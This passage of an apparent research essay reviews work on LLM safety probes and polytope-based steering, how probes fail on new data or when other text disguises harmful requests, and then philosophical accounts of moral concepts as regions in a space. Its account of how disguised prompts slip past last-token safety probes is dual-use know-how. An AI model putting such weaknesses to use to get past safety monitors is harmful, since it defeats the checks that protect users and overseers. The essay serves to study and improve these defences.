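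The encoder makes the results harder to interpret geometrically. It computes 16,384 features by taking weighted sums of the activation's coordinates and setting negative results to zero. The safe region is a polytope in the space of these features, but in the original representation space it can consist of separate pieces. For example, if the activation is a single number $h$ and the features are $f_1=\max(0,h)$ and $f_2=\max(0,-h)$, the facet $-f_1-f_2 \le -1$ makes $h$ safe at 1 or above and at −1 or below, but unsafe in between. On seven of the attacks, SaP without the encoder left Ministral with an average attack success rate of 51.5%, no better than the 48% without a defence. Adding the encoder cut it to 1.7%. Qwen2 did about as well without the encoder as with it, so flat boundaries in the original space may be enough for some models.

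Chen and colleagues also steered with an ordinary neural network classifier that had as many parameters as SaP. It classified test examples more accurately than the polytope (97% against 91% on Llama 2) but was much worse for steering. With the classifier, one attack on Ministral succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 2% under SaP. Because the polytope steered better despite classifying less accurately, its success in steering isn't evidence that the true safe region has flat sides.

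Different facets came to respond to different harms, such as kidnapping, sexual content and bullying, although the training labels were only "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers found this by masking parts of the text, so the facets may be responding to vocabulary. Extra facets helped moderately on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled with 14 categories of harm. Ministral's accuracy rose from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40.

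### Cones and cylinders

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat facets with cones and cylinders. The paper tests the new shapes only as classifiers on BeaverTails, with no steering or attack experiments.

Each cone encloses a set of unsafe activations. It has a tip $a$, an axis $u$ of length 1 and an opening angle $\alpha$, measured from the axis. A point $z$ is unsafe if

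$$(z-a)\cdot u > \lVert z-a\rVert\cos\alpha$$

which means that the line from the tip to $z$ makes an angle of less than $\alpha$ with the axis. Suppose the tip is at (4, 0), the axis runs along the first coordinate and $\alpha$ is 45°. The point (6, 1) is unsafe, at an angle of about 27°, and (6, 5) is safe, at about 68°. A flat facet at $x = 4$ would exclude both. At 90° the cone opens into a half-space, so a flat facet is a special case of a cone.

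When the unsafe region is a cone, the safe region outside it need not be convex. In the example, (6, 5) and (6, −5) are both safe, but the point halfway between them, (6, 0), is inside the cone and therefore unsafe. The averaging argument for polytopes doesn't apply to such a safe region, so a large advantage for cones would be evidence that the argument's assumptions are wrong.

Cylinders and cones have so far been only slightly more accurate than polytopes. Uehara and colleagues trained classifiers with 36 constraints on activations from Qwen3.5-9B, covering all 14 categories at once. On held-out examples, the polytope was 94.0% accurate, the cylinders 95.0% and the cones 95.6%. They attribute the polytope's lower accuracy to its facet vectors, which they left at different lengths while normalising those of the other shapes. Doubling both $\phi_k$ and $\xi_k$ leaves the half-space unchanged,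 so the length of a facet vector doesn't affect the shape of the region. If they are right, the difference in accuracy comes from training and is little evidence about the geometry.

The cylinder results support this reading. A cylinder constraint keeps safe activations outside a tube around the axis and between two parallel planes. During training, 27 of the 36 tubes shrank to a radius of zero, which left only the planes. A region with mostly flat sides therefore reached 95.0% once its vectors were normalised, within 0.6 points of the cones. Uehara and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each category. Twelve categories had results for both cones and the polytope from the same starting method, and cones did better in five of them, worse in five and equally well in two.

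They also report that two facets are usually enough for one category when a sparse autoencoder supplies the features, which they take as support for the linear representation hypothesis. I think this support is weak, because training also adjusts the autoencoder, which can rearrange the features until flat boundaries work. Their method also chooses the number of facets with a clustering score that isn't defined for a single cluster, so it couldn't have returned a single half-space.

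In a small test on 482 prompts, Qwen2-1.5B blocked 82.4% of harmful prompts without any defence. Adding a polytope raised this to 84.1%, but the share of helpful prompts that got through fell from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar data

Uehara and colleagues' accuracy figures come from held-out examples in the same collection as the training data. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) also trained and tested on the same collection each time. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, they report similarly encouraging results for probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts flagged with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, was 99% on the part of WildJailbreak without adversarial prompts, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe did slightly better than WildGuard, a safety model more than 500 times the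 probe's size. The probe is a six-layer nonlinear network, so its results can't support Khatri and colleagues' conclusion that safety information is linearly separable.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activation at a prompt's last token, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. The researchers then tested them on two new collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on harmless prompts from the Dolly collection.

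The paper reports a drop of 15 to 99 percentage points, but the losses were very uneven. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on the harmful collections and by only 4 to 21 on Dolly. One probe detected none of the HarmBench requests. Random guessing would have caught about half, so these probes had learned something that made the new harmful requests look harmless. The harmless training prompts were instructions, while one of the two harmful training sets consisted of questions. The probes trained on that set did worst, and they may have learned to treat instructions as harmless.

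Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on the familiar collections. This shows that surface patterns were enough to tell the collections apart, though not that the probes relied on them.
- **Cleaned prompts.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt and kept its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92% of these prompts as harmful.
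- **Paraphrases.** When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to remove the original phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless.
- **Trigger words.** On harmless prompts from XSTest that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process, the false alarm rate was 40 to 80%.

The models themselves did much better when Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe. They were right at least 96.5% of the time on four of the original collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers don't report this test for the cleaned prompts, which would have been the more demanding comparison.

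Two studies report less dramatic results from holding out one dataset at a time and training on the rest. Both measure AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets and four models. AUC was at least 0.996 in ordinary tests and between 0.829 and 0.920 on held-out datasets. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) used seven benchmarks and nine models, and the AUC of the best single-layer probe fell from 0.941 to 0.842.

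These losses look smaller than Wang and colleagues' partly because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Suppose a probe flags prompts that score above 3.9, new harmful prompts score 3 and 3.5, and new harmless ones score 1 and 1.5. The probe misses both harmful prompts, but its AUC is 1 because it scores them above the harmless ones. Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught only 43% of HarmBench at its fixed threshold, although its overall AUC was 0.912. A developer could fix a misplaced threshold with a few new examples, but would first need to know that the data had changed.

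### Three explanations of failure

A probe could fail on new data because its boundary has the wrong shape, because its training examples were too narrow, or because the model does not represent harm as a single concept that a boundary could mark off. Each problem needs a different remedy.

A more flexible boundary trained on the same examples mostly does no better on new ones, so shape is probably not the main problem. In Wang and colleagues' study, a small neural network misclassified the cleaned prompts about as often as linear probes did. In Fomin's, a neural network had an AUC of 0.841 on held-out datasets for Llama, against 0.912 for a linear probe. These results suggest that adding flexibility is a poor remedy, but they don't prove that the right boundary is flat, because flexible boundaries can also fit accidents of the training data more closely.

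Sim and Park's results give some support to simpler boundaries. They compared optimised probes with scores based only on the average activations of safe and unsafe prompts. The optimised probes separated the two kinds of prompt about 2.6 times as sharply on the training benchmarks, but most of that advantage was specific to the training data. On the three hardest held-out benchmarks, their separation was slightly lower than that of the averages, at 0.85 against 0.95.

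A probe may also fail because it reads the wrong token, and changing the shape of the boundary at that token can't fix this. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes for three models on the last token of plainly worded prompts. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64 to 87% of the same requests when other text disguised them. Making the probes up to 16 times wider helped little or not at all for two models and made the third model's probe worse. Wherever Doda could locate the original request inside a missed prompt, the same probe gave a high score there.

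This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every harmless XSTest prompt also had a high score at some token. A better test used a model of how activations change over the whole prompt, fitted to the same plain examples. It caught 97 to 98% of the disguised requests and raised false alarms on 6 to 15% of XSTest prompts, compared with 23 to 36% for the last-token probes. Activations at earlier tokens apparently carried information that the last-token probes missed. Doda hasn't yet tested whether prompt length contributes to the result.

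There is a stronger case that narrow training examples explain why some probes detect so few harmful requests. Doda's probes, including those for Llama-3.1-8B, detected 96 to 100% of HarmBench requests, while Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model caught only 7.5% and 29%. The probes differ in other ways too, but their training data is the most obvious explanation. Sim and Park's single-layer probes, when trained on six other benchmarks, also had an average AUC of 0.975 on XSTest. They usually ranked dangerous requests above harmless ones that sound dangerous, so they can't be detecting only trigger words.

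Adding more data doesn't necessarily stop a probe from relying on cues other than harm. Most of Fomin's datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the right label by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets raised accuracy on one held-out dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, which suggests that those directions also carry information about harm. A more direct test would add Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts to the harmless training examples, so that phrasing no longer predicts the label.

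If a model has no single representation of harm, a direction learned from some kinds of harmful prompts should fail on others, even with good training data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this with difference-of-means directions from nine collections of malicious prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a direction computed from eight collections separated the ninth from harmless prompts with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96, respectively. In Gemma-4-12B, the AUC was only 0.74, and directions from different collections had an average cosine similarity of 0.18.

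David and Fomin added a short instruction to classify the prompt and read Gemma's activation at the end of the instruction. This raised the average cosine between the probe directions for nine prompt collections to 0.90 and the AUC to about 0.93. The instruction didn't have to mention harm, and even an irrelevant fact about the ocean raised the AUC to about the same level. The earlier low cosine, which had suggested that Gemma had several unrelated representations of harm, was therefore due at least partly to where they had read the activations. The shared direction might not represent harm, however, because David and Fomin compared all nine collections with the same harmless prompts. They don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

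The labels also cover different kinds of harm. A request for a weapon is dangerous because of its content, whereas an instruction hidden in a web page to forward someone's emails is malicious because of who wrote it and where it appears. A model could understand both without representing them along one direction. A polytope can give each kind of harm its own facet, but the facets would then correspond to the harms in its training data, and we would have no reason to expect them to exclude a new kind.

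## Moral concepts as regions around typical cases

A safety probe learns its boundary from labelled examples, and a new kind of harm may still fall on the safe side. Another way to classify a new case is to compare it with typical ones, for example by asking whether an unfamiliar act is more like a typical theft or a typical favour. On this view, a moral concept is a region of cases around a typical example. Philosophers worked on this idea long before researchers looked for refusal directions in language models, and Paul Churchland described it in terms of network activations.

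### Churchland's divided space

Paul Churchland began working with neural networks in about 1986, according to Brown's (2026) post *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He used the artificial networks of the time as simple models of the brain. One network learned to tell faces from other images and male faces from female ones, and to recognise a few people by name. Training divided the representation space of its middle layer into a region for faces and another for everything else, then split the face region by sex, with a small cluster for each named person.

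In 1998 Churchland suggested that some layer of the human brain divides up situations in a similar way. It would separate morally significant acts from the rest, bad acts from praiseworthy ones, and then lying from stealing or betrayal. Each category would have a prototype, the location where typical examples land, and the brain would assign a new situation to the category with the nearest prototype. He labelled his diagram of this space "conjectural" and had no measurements of it.

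In a later essay, *Rules* (2015), Churchland describes a child who sees a classmate, Johnny, try to take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. Within a second, she classifies the act as theft. This leads her to expect that Michael will be upset and that a noisy quarrel will follow. If she then learns that Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny, she has to reclassify what she saw. Churchland thinks moral arguments work in much the same way, with each side pointing out similarities that might lead the other to reclassify the case. In the abortion debate, both sides can accept that innocent people have a right to live and still disagree about whether an early fetus is more like a person or a cluster of cells.

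### The case against stored rules

Churchland argues against the view that people behave morally by consulting rules stated in language. Chimpanzees have no language, yet an adult will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant and give the food back. Churchland also describes a relative, Aunt Betty, who could no longer form or understand sentences after a stroke but still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. Another example is a congressman who said on television that the Ten Commandments were the foundation of morality but could name only three of them.

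Churchland also argues that the brain is too slow to rely on searching through rules or possible moves. A basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules could not find the relevant one in time to use it. A chess player has about 30 legal moves per turn, so looking two moves ahead for each side means checking 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. Churchland puts the brain's fastest cyclic processes at about 100 cycles per second, so at one sequence per cycle the search would take more than two hours.

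These arguments are good evidence that people don't recite rules to themselves before acting, but weaker evidence that people don't follow any. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and Aunt Betty may have followed moral rules in the same way. The speed argument applies only to a system that checks its rules one at a time. A network layer can check thousands of conditions at once, as the safety polytope does when it compares an activation with all its facets. Churchland still needs to show that prototypes describe a network's moral knowledge better than a set of unspoken conditions would.

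### Clark on moral talk

Clark (2000), in *Word and Action*, accepts that know-how built from examples supports human expertise, but argues that it can't explain moral thought by itself, because moral thought also depends on language, which people use as a tool to extend more basic kinds of thinking. Churchland's reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), calls Clark's essay a step forward "from which there should be no retreat" and grants that an account of brain mechanisms alone would miss something vital. In a further response, *Making Moral Space* (2000), Clark finds the remaining disagreement hard to pin down but thinks it concerns the role of moral talk and the nature of morality.

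In the 2015 essay, Churchland seems to retreat a little from that concession by telling readers to think of synaptic weights (the strengths of connections between neurons) instead of rules. An example suggests why Clark's point matters. Suppose a purchasing officer has learned to recognise bribes from stories about envelopes of cash. She sees a supplier's box of chocolates as a kindness until a colleague asks whether she would mind a rival supplier finding out, and then she classifies the same chocolates with the cash.

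Churchland can say that the question moved her activation into another region. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the question was a good reason to reconsider when an advertisement for chocolates would not have been. Explicit rules also help people whose prototypes differ. If the company bans gifts worth more than $20, two officers with different ideas of a typical bribe can still reach the same decision.

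### Comparing differently built spaces

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection in the 1990s. On Churchland's account, two people share a concept if it has a similar position in their spaces. But no two brains have the same neurons, so their spaces have different axes, usually in different numbers, and positions in them can't be compared directly. Matching the axes by what they represent would require a prior account of when two representations have the same content, which the theory was meant to provide.

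Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 that the spaces don't need to share axes. They trained networks of different sizes, some with differently coded inputs, to classify colours. For each network, they measured the distance between its activations for every pair of colours, then correlated one network's distances with another's. The correlations were high even between networks that differed in size and input code.

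Suppose one network represents a white lie, a theft and a fraud at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), and another represents them at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 7). The distances from lie to theft, theft to fraud and lie to fraud are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second. The two sets of distances have a correlation of 1, even though the coordinates have nothing obvious in common.

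This is a good answer to the claim that comparison is impossible. But it requires giving both networks the same inputs, which is easier with colours than with a remark that one person hears as a joke and another as an insult. Matching distances also don't guarantee the same judgments, since two people could agree on how much a white lie resembles fraud and still disagree about whether white lies are wrong.

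### Peterson's five principles

The most detailed attempt to build a moral space draws on Peter Gärdenfors, who treats concepts as regions in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. Colours, the standard example, can be arranged by hue, intensity and lightness so that light blue is near ice blue and far from mahogany red. Gärdenfors uses prototypes, or typical cases, to explain how children learn concepts from few examples. A child can classify a penguin as a bird without knowing a definition, by noticing that it is more like a crow than a typical fish.

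Peterson (2017), who names Gärdenfors as his inspiration, applies the idea to the ethics of technology. Each point in his space is a case, a situation in which someone has to choose between options. The distance between two points represents how morally different the cases are. He proposes five principles, each setting a condition for an option to be right.

| Principle | An option is right only if |
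|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | its benefits exceed its costs by at least as much as any alternative's do |
| Precautionary | reasonable precautions guard against uncertain but non-negligible threats |
| Sustainability | it does not seriously deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term |
| Autonomy | it does not make the people affected less free or less able to govern themselves |
| Fairness | it does not create unfair inequalities among the people affected |

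Each principle has a paradigm case and governs every case that is closer to that paradigm than to any other. Mathematicians call this division a Voronoi tessellation. Shea (2019), reviewing Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*, gives China's internet censorship as the paradigm for autonomy and the choice of safety improvements in cars as the paradigm for cost-benefit. Peterson allows a paradigm to be identified either by a direct reason to think that a case is typical or by averaging the positions of cases that the principle clearly covers.

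Ideally, the method uses one principle to decide each case and gives the others no weight, whereas the usual practice is to weigh principles against each other. Peterson bases the method on Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike.

### Why the regions are convex

Let $p$ be the paradigm of one principle, $q$ the paradigm of another, and $x$ a new case. With ordinary straight-line distance, $x$ belongs with $p$ if

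$$\lVert x-p\rVert \le \lVert x-q\rVert$$

Squaring both sides and expanding gives

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,p\cdot x + \lVert p\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot x + \lVert q\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ cancels, which leaves

$$2\,(q-p)\cdot x \;\le\; \lVert q\rVert^2-\lVert p\rVert^2$$

This is a half-space whose boundary perpendicularly bisects the segment between the two paradigms. With five principles, a case must satisfy four such inequalities to fall under $p$, so the region for each principle is a polytope.

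It follows that the region is convex. Write any one of the inequalities as $w\cdot x\le c$. If cases $x$ and $y$ both satisfy it and $t$ is between 0 and 1, then

$$w\cdot\big(tx+(1-t)y\big)=t\,(w\cdot x)+(1-t)\,(w\cdot y)\le c$$

so every case between them satisfies it too. The same holds for all four inequalities together.

A description based on typical cases can therefore be equivalent to one based on flat boundaries. If $p$ and $q$ are the average activations of two groups, $q-p$ is the difference of means. With the averages (1, 1) and (4, 5) from the example of inconsiderate and considerate sentences, the inequality becomes 6$x$ + 8$y$ ≤ 39. Dividing by 10 gives 0.6$x$ + 0.8$y$ ≤ 3.9, the boundary the researcher drew.

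Convexity rules out an exception that lies between two cases under the same principle. Suppose a hospital must decide whether patients may try an untested treatment, and it describes each case by the severity of the illness and the uncertainty of the treatment's effects. It wants to apply autonomy to a patient with a mild rash, at (1, 2), and to a dying patient with no other options, at (9, 2). But it wants to apply precaution to a patient at (5, 2), whose serious illness responds well to existing drugs.

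If the autonomy paradigm is at (5, 1) and the precaution paradigm is at (5, 6), the boundary is at an uncertainty of 3.5, and autonomy governs all three patients. Moving the precaution paradigm to (5, 2), where the exception lies, lowers the boundary to 1.5, and precaution then governs all three. No placement of the two paradigms makes precaution govern only the exception, because (5, 2) is halfway between the two cases that autonomy is supposed to govern.

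One solution is to give autonomy two paradigms, at (1, 2) and (9, 2), and keep precaution at (5, 2). Each patient then falls under the intended principle, but autonomy covers two separate regions, which together are not convex. With enough paradigms, the method can reproduce any set of decisions, since each case can serve as its own paradigm. Agreement with past decisions would then be no evidence that moral concepts have a simple shape.

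The hospital could also add a coordinate for how much the patient stands to lose, which might move the middle case off the line between the others. This seems reasonable here, because the availability of good drugs makes the case different. But Cover's counting result shows that enough added coordinates make any labelling separable, so the claim that a principle's region is convex can be tested only if the coordinates are fixed before the exceptions are known.

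The derivation also depends on straight-line distance. City-block distance instead adds the differences along each coordinate. With paradigms at (0, 0) and (8, 4), the cases (5, 0) and (1, 12) are both closer to (0, 0) by this measure. Their midpoint, (3, 6), is 9 units from (0, 0) but only 7 from (8, 4), so it falls under the other principle. Whether a principle can have an exception between two cases it covers may therefore depend on a choice of distance measure that has no obvious moral justification.

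### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette (2017), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that people can't judge moral similarity without being told what kind of similarity to consider. One person might compare two cases by how catastrophic the consequences could be, and another by how fairly the risks are shared. Their answers would be about different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Lokhorst (2018), in another review of the book, *Martin Peterson*, makes the same objection and lists more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, any of which could serve as the standard of comparison.

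Peterson argues that people may be no better at comparing cases along dimensions chosen in advance than at judging their overall similarity, and that researchers should collect overall judgments first and look for the dimensions afterwards. This argument has some merit, since people can see that two faces are alike without being able to list the features they compared.

Steven Verheyen and Peterson tested the approach in 2020 with 475 students taking an engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University. They kept 392 after removing those who failed attention checks, said they had not understood the instructions or admitted to too little effort. The students read ten cases of 100 to 200 words, two for each principle. They chose a principle for each case and rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale. One group saw the principles before rating similarity and the other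 afterwards. The researchers told both groups to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities.

The researchers averaged the ratings and used multidimensional scaling to position the cases so that the distances between them matched the average dissimilarities as closely as possible. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases could not be told apart. The maps from the two groups were similar, so seeing the principles first did not produce the pattern.

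Verheyen and Peterson take the results as evidence of a shared moral space, partly because the reliability of the averages was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure is less impressive than it looks. Individual students' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other. If the average correlation between people is $r$, the standard formula for the reliability of an average over $n$ people is

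$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r$ = 0.29 and the 173 students in that group, the reliability of the average is about 0.99. An average over so many people is stable even if they agree only weakly. It would also be stable if half of them compared cases by consequences and the other half by fairness, which was Shrader-Frechette's worry.

A separate analysis addresses that worry more directly. It fitted a shared map, with weights that stretched or shrank the map's dimensions for each student. If some students had used completely different standards, some of their weights should have been near zero, but the lowest was 0.76. The students seem to have had something in common, although they didn't agree closely on which principle applied. The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case, but only 9% of students chose it for all ten.

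The maps fit the averages better than chance, but on one test the margin was small. Scaling measures how badly a map fits with a number called stress, so lower is better. In three dimensions, both groups' maps had a stress of 0.088, just under the cutoff of 0.092 derived from random data. Even random data fit fairly well because a three-dimensional map of ten points has 24 adjustable numbers, not counting its position and orientation. The maps did much better on another test, which shuffled the students' own ratings. At most about one shuffle in a thousand fit as well as the real data.

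However, most of the structure came from the similarity between the two cases for each principle. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, most of the 32 possible sets failed the shuffling test. In Peterson's method, the boundary between two principles depends on where their paradigms lie relative to each other. The survey therefore gives good evidence that some cases belong together, but much less evidence about where the boundaries are. It doesn't test convexity, because none of the cases was chosen to lie between two others under the same principle.

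### Whether similarity presupposes the verdict

The students may have rated two cases as similar because they already thought the same principle applied to both. Verheyen and Peterson made a second map using only the students' choices of principle, treating two cases as similar if a student had chosen the same one for both. It closely resembled the map from the similarity ratings. They see this as a sign that the larger distances reflect real differences of opinion about which principles apply. But one would also expect the two maps to look alike if the students judged moral similarity largely by deciding which principle applies.

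They come close to accepting this when they discuss W. D. Ross, who held that people have to weigh several duties against each other to find out what they should do. They write that their model doesn't capture this weighing, because similarity judgments describe the situation after it has happened. Distance can then record a judgment and help check it for consistency, but it can't help someone who doesn't yet know how to weigh the considerations in a new case. Shea makes a related complaint that, in Peterson's book, the need to balance competing considerations keeps returning in other forms, such as disagreement about which paradigm is closest.

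The wording of the case descriptions may also have determined some of the answers. Shrader-Frechette points out that the climate case in Peterson's book mentions only sustainability, so unsurprisingly most respondents chose the sustainability principle. The description omits that poorer countries caused the least warming and will suffer the most from it, and including this information might have led more people to choose fairness. Professional philosophers were less united even on the short version. According to Shea, only 41% of them applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson treats as its paradigm.

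Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles. Four or six paradigms would divide the space just as neatly, so a tessellation is no evidence for any particular list. Verheyen and Peterson accept that the confusion between autonomy and fairness could be a reason to merge the two principles. Scaling might therefore help improve the list, but it can only compare principles whose cases someone has thought to include.

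Their use of several paradigms per principle creates a further problem. They suggest drawing one tessellation for each way of picking a single paradigm per principle, then measuring how far a principle applies by the share of tessellations in which it governs the case. They intend this to allow for borderline cases. The hospital example has two tessellations, one with autonomy at (1, 2) and one with autonomy at (9, 2). The dying patient at (9, 2) falls under autonomy in only one of them, so autonomy applies to this patient to a degree of one half, and the patient would count as borderline despite being a paradigm of autonomy.

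### From moral maps to machines

In 2019 Peterson proposed using the method to align autonomous systems with human values. People would supply paradigm cases and judgments of similarity, and the system would apply the principle whose paradigm was closest to its situation. He sees the main advantage as practical, because engineers wouldn't need to write down a utility function (a formula that assigns a number to every outcome) or settle which ethical theory is correct. He accepts that the majority could be wrong about a moral question, so the proposal aims at agreement with human judgment and not necessarily at moral truth.

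Avoiding a utility function is attractive because any mistake in the formula could lead a capable system to pursue the wrong thing. But the system still has to apply whichever principle it chooses. Under the cost-benefit principle, it must compare the benefits and costs of every option, which brings back much of the problem. Under the precautionary and fairness principles, it must decide which measures are "reasonable" and which inequalities are "unfair", words that Shrader-Frechette thinks could justify contradictory actions.

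The system also has to find the position of its own situation on the map. In the survey, each case got its position from hundreds of people who compared it with nine others. A self-driving car can't wait for that, so it would need to predict how people would compare the cases. Errors in those predictions could do as much damage as errors in a utility function, and they might be harder to spot.

A language model might offer a shortcut, because it already represents situations as points. Brown argues that Churchland's account applies to these models despite changes in technology since the 1980s, and that their maps should contain some human knowledge about the world, learned second-hand from text. A developer could average the model's activations for typical cases of each concept and classify new cases by the nearest average. Sim and Park's experiments with safety probes give this some support,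 since scores based on averages held up slightly better than optimised probes on the hardest new benchmarks.

People may judge two cases to be similar because they reach the same verdict on both. Measured distances avoid this problem, but they also reflect topic, wording and format. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged many harmless prompts that were structured like harmful ones. Before using such distances, a developer would have to find the part of the space in which closeness means moral similarity, which requires examples that people have already judged.

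## Reasons that change with context: can a norm have a shape?

Two acts can be alike in nearly every respect and still deserve opposite verdicts, because one fact changes how the other facts count. This is a problem for classifying a new case by its nearest typical case, which assumes that similar acts deserve the same verdict. Some philosophers conclude that right acts have no pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. If so, researchers who look for the shape of a norm in a network's activations may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

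### Holism about reasons

Holism about reasons is the view that a consideration which counts for an act in one case can count against it, or not at all, in another. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example about belief. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe the object is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, so the usual reason is absent rather than outweighed. Reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life, it can be a reason to do the act.

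The opposite view, atomism, holds that a consideration counts the same way wherever it occurs. A weighted sum of facts is strictly atomist because each fact has the same weight in every case. So if the coordinates of a space are the morally relevant facts, a direction in that space can't represent a reason that counts for an act in one case and against it in another.

Context can alter a reason in several ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it. A receptive audience enables this reason, an unduly sombre mood intensifies it, and offensiveness can defeat it, so that the humour no longer counts in the remark's favour. Let $d$ be 1 if the consideration is present and 0 if not, and let $c$ do the same for a feature of the context. A simple formula for what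 the consideration contributes is

$$(\alpha+\beta c)\,d=\alpha d+\beta cd$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the context intensifies the reason when $\beta$ is positive and weakens it when $\beta$ is between $-\alpha$ and 0. It defeats the reason when $\beta=-\alpha$ and reverses it when $\beta$ is lower still. An enabler has $\alpha=0$ and a positive $\beta$, so the consideration counts only when the enabler is present. The context has no term of its own, which fits the holist's claim that an enabler is not itself a reason. For instance, the absence of duress allows a promise to count as a reason, but it is not itself a reason to keep the promise.

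The formula also shows that holism doesn't rule out moral principles, because a short rule can describe how a reason varies. Dancy also defends particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles. His opponents, the generalists, point out that Kant seems to have accepted reasons that vary with context. For Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the act is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". That seems too strong for the joke, because humour matters largely because people enjoy it, so it is no accident that humour stops counting when nobody would enjoy it.

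### Learning a moral word from examples

Shapelessness is the claim that the acts to which a moral term applies share no pattern describable in non-moral terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains how this could be true by comparing moral terms with the word "game" as Wittgenstein described it. One game can share a feature with a second, and the second a different feature with a third, although no feature is common to all three. Wrong acts might resemble one another in the same overlapping way.

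Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from how judgments respond to descriptive information. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that it saved a life and judges it right. The person judges it wrong again after learning that it also cost many more lives.

One of their arguments, as Tsu presents it, starts from the fact that people can learn a moral word from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases. The best explanation is that they have learned a pattern, however complicated. For the four games, the pattern could be "has the first shared feature, or the second, or the third". This is more than a list of the games, because it would also cover a fifth game with one of those features. According to Tsu, they regard a second argument as decisive.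 It relies on the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. If wrong acts shared no descriptive pattern, it would be incredible that people could pick them out so consistently.

In reply to the first argument, Tsu says that people could be competent without any such pattern. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they learn features of typical birds rather than a feature shared by all birds. Work on default reasoning suggests that people learn generalisations with exceptions. For example, they infer that a bird called Tweety can fly, then change their minds when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.

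Neither of these two accounts requires a feature that all birds share, but a concept can have a pattern without one. If a bird is whatever lies closer to a typical bird than to a typical fish, birds occupy a region with a flat boundary, like the regions in Peterson's moral space. A generalisation with a finite list of exceptions is also a pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need only a pattern that extends to new cases, and both accounts provide one. Against the second argument, Tsu points out that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and compositions. Tsu calls "jadeite or nephrite" a trivial pattern, but anyone who had learned to recognise both minerals could use it to sort new stones, so this example also seems to support Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

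Another of Tsu's replies, which draws on John McDowell, is harder to answer. On this view, people apply a moral word in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a way of life. A Chinese observer may see filial piety when an elderly man in a colourful costume dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice what they have in common and still not understand why they count as filial piety. But this foreigner has seen only one kind of pious act. The evidence would be stronger if someone had seen hundreds of varied examples and still couldn't classify new ones.

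Tsu also objects that "similar at the descriptive level" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a measure of similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are similar on some measures but not others. Peterson's method had the same problem, since changing the distance measure could change which principle governed a case.

### Patterns that nobody can state

Even if competence requires a pattern, the pattern could be too complicated to put into words. Tsu cites Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case it is strange that nobody has stated it. The objection assumes that people can state whatever they can learn. But people can't state most of the grammar they know, and a trained network can store in millions of weights a pattern that no one could turn into a definition.

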